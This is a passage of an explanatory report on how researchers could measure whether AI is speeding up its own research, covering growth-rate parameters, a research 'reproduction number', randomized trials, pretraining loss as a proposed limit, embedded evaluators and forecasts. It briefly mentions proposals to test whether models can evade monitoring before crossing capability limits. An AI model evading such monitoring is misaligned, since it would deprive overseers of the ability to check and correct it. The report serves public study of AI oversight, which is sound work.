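Researchers have proposed measurements that could distinguish between the views sooner than economic output will. The most informative ones would track how much AI progress speeds up further AI research, but they require data that only AI companies have.

### The shape of growth

Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose estimating how the speed of improvement changes as capability rises. If I is capability, the quantity to estimate is:

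p = d log(dI/dt) / d log I

p is the percentage by which improvement speeds up when capability rises by 1 percent. Steady exponential growth has a p of 1. If p stayed clearly above 1, capability would become infinite at a finite date. People who expect a software explosion should expect p to pass 1 once AI does the research, while Thorstad and Naam should expect it to stay below 1. Outsiders can try to test this with published benchmark scores. Anbar Jafari and colleagues recommend running the test on two separate sets of benchmarks and checking that the results agree.

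The answer depends heavily on the scale, however. Progress that is linear on Epoch AI's capability index is exponential on METR's time horizon, so p is 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second. Even moving the zero point can change p. If capability is 100 and p is 1, adding 100 to every score raises p to 2 without any change in the AI systems. These examples show that p can depend on how researchers weight or rescale the benchmarks, although Anbar Jafari and colleagues state that it doesn't.

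Growing investment can also look like feedback. If AI contributed nothing to research, and each year's gain in capability were proportional to a supply of compute that quadrupled every year, capability would eventually quadruple every year too. The measured p would then be 1, right at the threshold. Deliberate slowdowns distort the curve the other way. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security.

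Early data would decide little even on a perfect scale. Suppose again that λ is 1.2 and β is 1, so that each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and that the first takes a year:

| Doublings completed | Time when accelerating | Time at a steady pace | Lead over the steady path, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 years | 3 years | About 2 |
| 6 | 4.4 years | 6 years | About 8 |
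| 10 | 5.8 years | 10 years | About 21 |

The last column assumes that each doubling is a doubling of the time horizon and adds five index points. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, so the uncertainty in one model's score is more than three times the lead after three doublings. Using many models reduces the noise, but AI would already have improved a great deal by the time the lead was obvious.

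Even if everyone agrees that AI progress has accelerated, that doesn't establish the cause. Epoch AI's index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This acceleration was about as large as the speed-up METR later measured at Anthropic, and it happened when AI could do very little research.

### A reproduction number for research

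A more direct approach is to measure the feedback. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in an epidemic is how many new infections each infection causes. For AI research it is:

R = (gain × share that survives) / rise in difficulty

The gain is the percentage by which research productivity could rise when AI's research ability improves by 1 percent. Some of that gain is lost in review, testing and training before it reaches the next system. The rise in difficulty is the percentage by which productivity falls, for the same 1 percent improvement, because the easier ideas are gone. When R is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the growth equation's terms, R is λ/β, with λ reduced by the losses in review, testing and training.

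Suppose the gain is 2 and the rise in difficulty is 1. If 40 percent of the gain survives, R is 0.8. If the company speeds up its reviews so that 60 percent survives, R rises to 1.2, even though the models haven't changed. The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence, and a benchmark can't show when a company crosses it.

Progress needn't look different just after R passes 1, either. Suppose R is 1.1, an improvement takes six months to produce a better AI researcher, and a small lead over the expected path would shrink by 63 percent a year without feedback. With feedback, the lead grows by about 7 percent a year in Burtsev's equations, which would be very hard to detect. Extra staff or chips could raise that to at most 21 percent, because the lead can multiply by no more than R in each six-month cycle. Conversely, a company can progress very fast with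 R below 1 if it spends enough.

The views imply different values of R. Naam's estimate corresponds to an R of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related threshold, and their calibration gives about 0.6 with the uplift Anthropic's staff reported, or a little over 1 if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. People who expect a software explosion need R to exceed 1 by the time AI does all the research, though not necessarily now.

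Measuring R at one company could miss part of the loop, because companies learn from one another. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from internal feedback, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements, neither can sustain compounding alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. An R above 1 could also be temporary, since in Burtsev's model it falls again as the good ideas in a line of research run out.

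The hardest part is establishing cause. Burtsev notes that existing evaluations measure pieces of the loop but don't identify how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later AI development. The proposed scale tracks how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks becomes. It handles price and quality well, but a task that earlier AI couldn't do at any price has no starting cost to compare with.

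### What companies could release

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a wish list of quantities that AI companies could measure and feasibly publish. Outsiders need several of them because the paper's model multiplies the responses around the loop, so their errors compound. If the central estimate of the product is 0.6 and each of three responses could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the product could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2. Even if the three errors are independent and partly cancel, a typical range is 0.3 to 1.2, which still includes the threshold.

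In METR's note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the most uncertain link is how much an increase in AI's capabilities raises the rate of algorithmic progress. To estimate that link, an outsider would need, for successive models, at least a capability score, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, and the research effort put into each, including experiment compute and the AI that researchers used. Cunningham and colleagues report that the feedback appears to be strengthening. A series of these figures could show whether they are right, so it would be more useful than another estimate for a single month.

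Companies released a lot of relevant data in the first half of 2026, including figures in the documents for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6. More such data would help, but a company's models, staff, chips and use of AI all grow together, so yearly totals can't show which of them caused the progress. A company could also publish the flattering series and withhold the others. Finding the cause requires changing one input while holding the rest fixed.

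### Withholding AI or compute from researchers

A company could randomly choose some research teams to work for a few months without its best AI, or with much less compute. A small trial of the first kind could settle a large disagreement. In Greenblatt's model, AI can have made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast only if the labour uplift is almost four, whereas Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly above 1.3. If the output of comparable teams typically differs by a factor of two, about six teams in each group would be enough to tell these two figures apart by the usual statistical standards.

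Scoring the teams' output would be harder than finding the teams, because the value of a research result may not be clear for months. A team without AI would also inherit code and ideas that AI had produced for everyone else, which would make the measured uplift too small, but people used to AI might work worse without it than they did before they had it, which would make the uplift too large. METR's second trial with open-source developers failed partly because developers declined to work without AI. An employer could avoid that problem by assigning the teams itself.

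Withholding compute would test how easily thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ from company spending ran from below zero to 2.58, so a trial has plenty of room to improve on them. But a mild trial would be almost useless. With equal weights on compute and labour, the production function predicts these results:

| σ | Output with half the usual compute | Output with a tenth of the usual compute |
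|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 43% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |

On the same assumption about how much teams differ, telling a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 would take about 2,200 teams in each group if the trial halved compute, but about 25 if it cut compute to a tenth. The larger cut would also show the kind of compute shortage that automation could cause. In this production function, the scarcity of compute depends only on its ratio to labour, so a team with a tenth of the compute faces the same shortage as a company with ten times the labour.

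After the trial, the teams' discoveries would have to be tested on the company's largest models, because Forethought and Epoch AI disagree about whether findings from small experiments carry over. Without this test, a team that made many small discoveries would look productive even if they failed at full scale.

### A shared measure of capability

All of these tests need a measure of capability that remains useful as AI improves, but ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the maximum. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025, and because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, a model can hardly score above 93 percent legitimately. Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, and Epoch's staff compare the scores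 with training compute to estimate how much progress came from better software.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026): pretraining loss, which is perplexity on another scale. On November 22 he published the company's record of this loss since GPT-3.5. Lower is better, and a loss of 0.76 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 47 percent, if the logarithm is natural, as is usual. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

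Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he links falling loss to new abilities: fluent conversation at about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He drew the links in hindsight, and AI was improving in other ways at the same time.

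Loss is a useful test of self-improvement only when considered together with compute. When training runs stop growing, loss should keep falling quickly if AI is becoming the main source of progress, but flatten out if the main source is chips and human researchers. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

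Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by altering the training data or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

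The first objection has good data behind it. These are OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI's index accelerated during those years, so anyone watching only loss would have missed the acceleration.

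Pachocki had conceded much of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the limitations he gave, including the missing gains from reasoning and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.6, but about a sixth if it is 0.3. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

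Comparisons between companies are possible but need cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI each test on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared, not the levels. Microsoft got OpenAI's permission to use its test set and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way.

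By December the dispute was narrower than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI also wanted to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan prefers a combination of capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working on site. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Kaplan means this as a safety measure, but the delay would also let outsiders compare the pace of research before and after researchers started using the model.

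Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Ever larger training runs therefore can't explain the progress of most of Anthropic's public models. But the figure doesn't cover all of them. Larger runs may also have contributed indirectly, because a company can use little compute to train a small model on the output of a large one.

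### What outside evaluators can publish

Embedded evaluators can see data that companies won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. These four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

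These arrangements let somebody outside the company check its claims, but the public still has to trust the evaluator. Redaction is also likely to disproportionately remove the evidence most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because competitors would most like to copy those details. Delays make reports out of date. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so they grow by almost 80 percent while a report is held back for three months.

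Some redactions may prove unnecessary. In Mowshowitz's article, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained loss figures. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after the report came out. A second evaluator with full access could check the first one's reasoning. Evaluators could also publish dated forecasts based on what they had seen, which anyone could score later without seeing the evidence.

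### Dated predictions

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Mechanize co-founder who used to work on forecasting at Epoch AI, debated the question in late 2026. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, and Erdil put it at about 20 percent. The gap was wider in 2025, when Patel introduced Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in the interview *AGI is still 30 years away* as expecting AGI in 2045 or later and finding an intelligence explosion implausible.

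Besiroglu expected explosive economic growth, but he compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when farming, transport, law and finance had all changed together. If he is right, fast progress should appear in many industries at about the same time, while if Kokotajlo is right, it should appear inside AI companies first. The order of events would therefore be evidence for one view over the other, even before anyone could say how far the acceleration would go.

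The outcome in 2029 will be weaker evidence than it sounds. Take Kokotajlo's figure as 50 percent, and suppose that someone trusts the two forecasters equally. If an explosion happens, that person should give Kokotajlo's view 71 percent of their trust. If none happens, Erdil's should get 62 percent. One event can't separate 50 percent from 20 percent, so forecasters need to make many predictions that come due earlier. Some of the existing ones will be hard to score:

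| Prediction | Due | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A SAR will probably arrive (AI Futures Project) | End of 2027 | No company is likely to test whether it would rather have the AI than its best researchers |
| Scaling will run out (Dettmers) | End of 2027 | Companies reveal little about their training runs |
| An avalanche of pretraining advances could begin (Pachocki) | As soon as 2027 | "Could" is compatible with any outcome |
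| Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo and Erdil) | End of 2028 | Both sides need to agree how much acceleration counts, and on which scale |

Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust new ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, predicted AI's progress. The institute later compared the forecasts with results up to the summer of 2025:

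| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. That is a reason to distrust low probabilities that rest mainly on general scepticism about AI. But the four results had overlapping causes, so they count as fewer than four independent tests, and all were about exams with clear answers. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting whether automated research accelerates, because it hasn't happened before. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on its short-term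 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a good record on benchmarks would not by itself show whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is the better guide to 2029.
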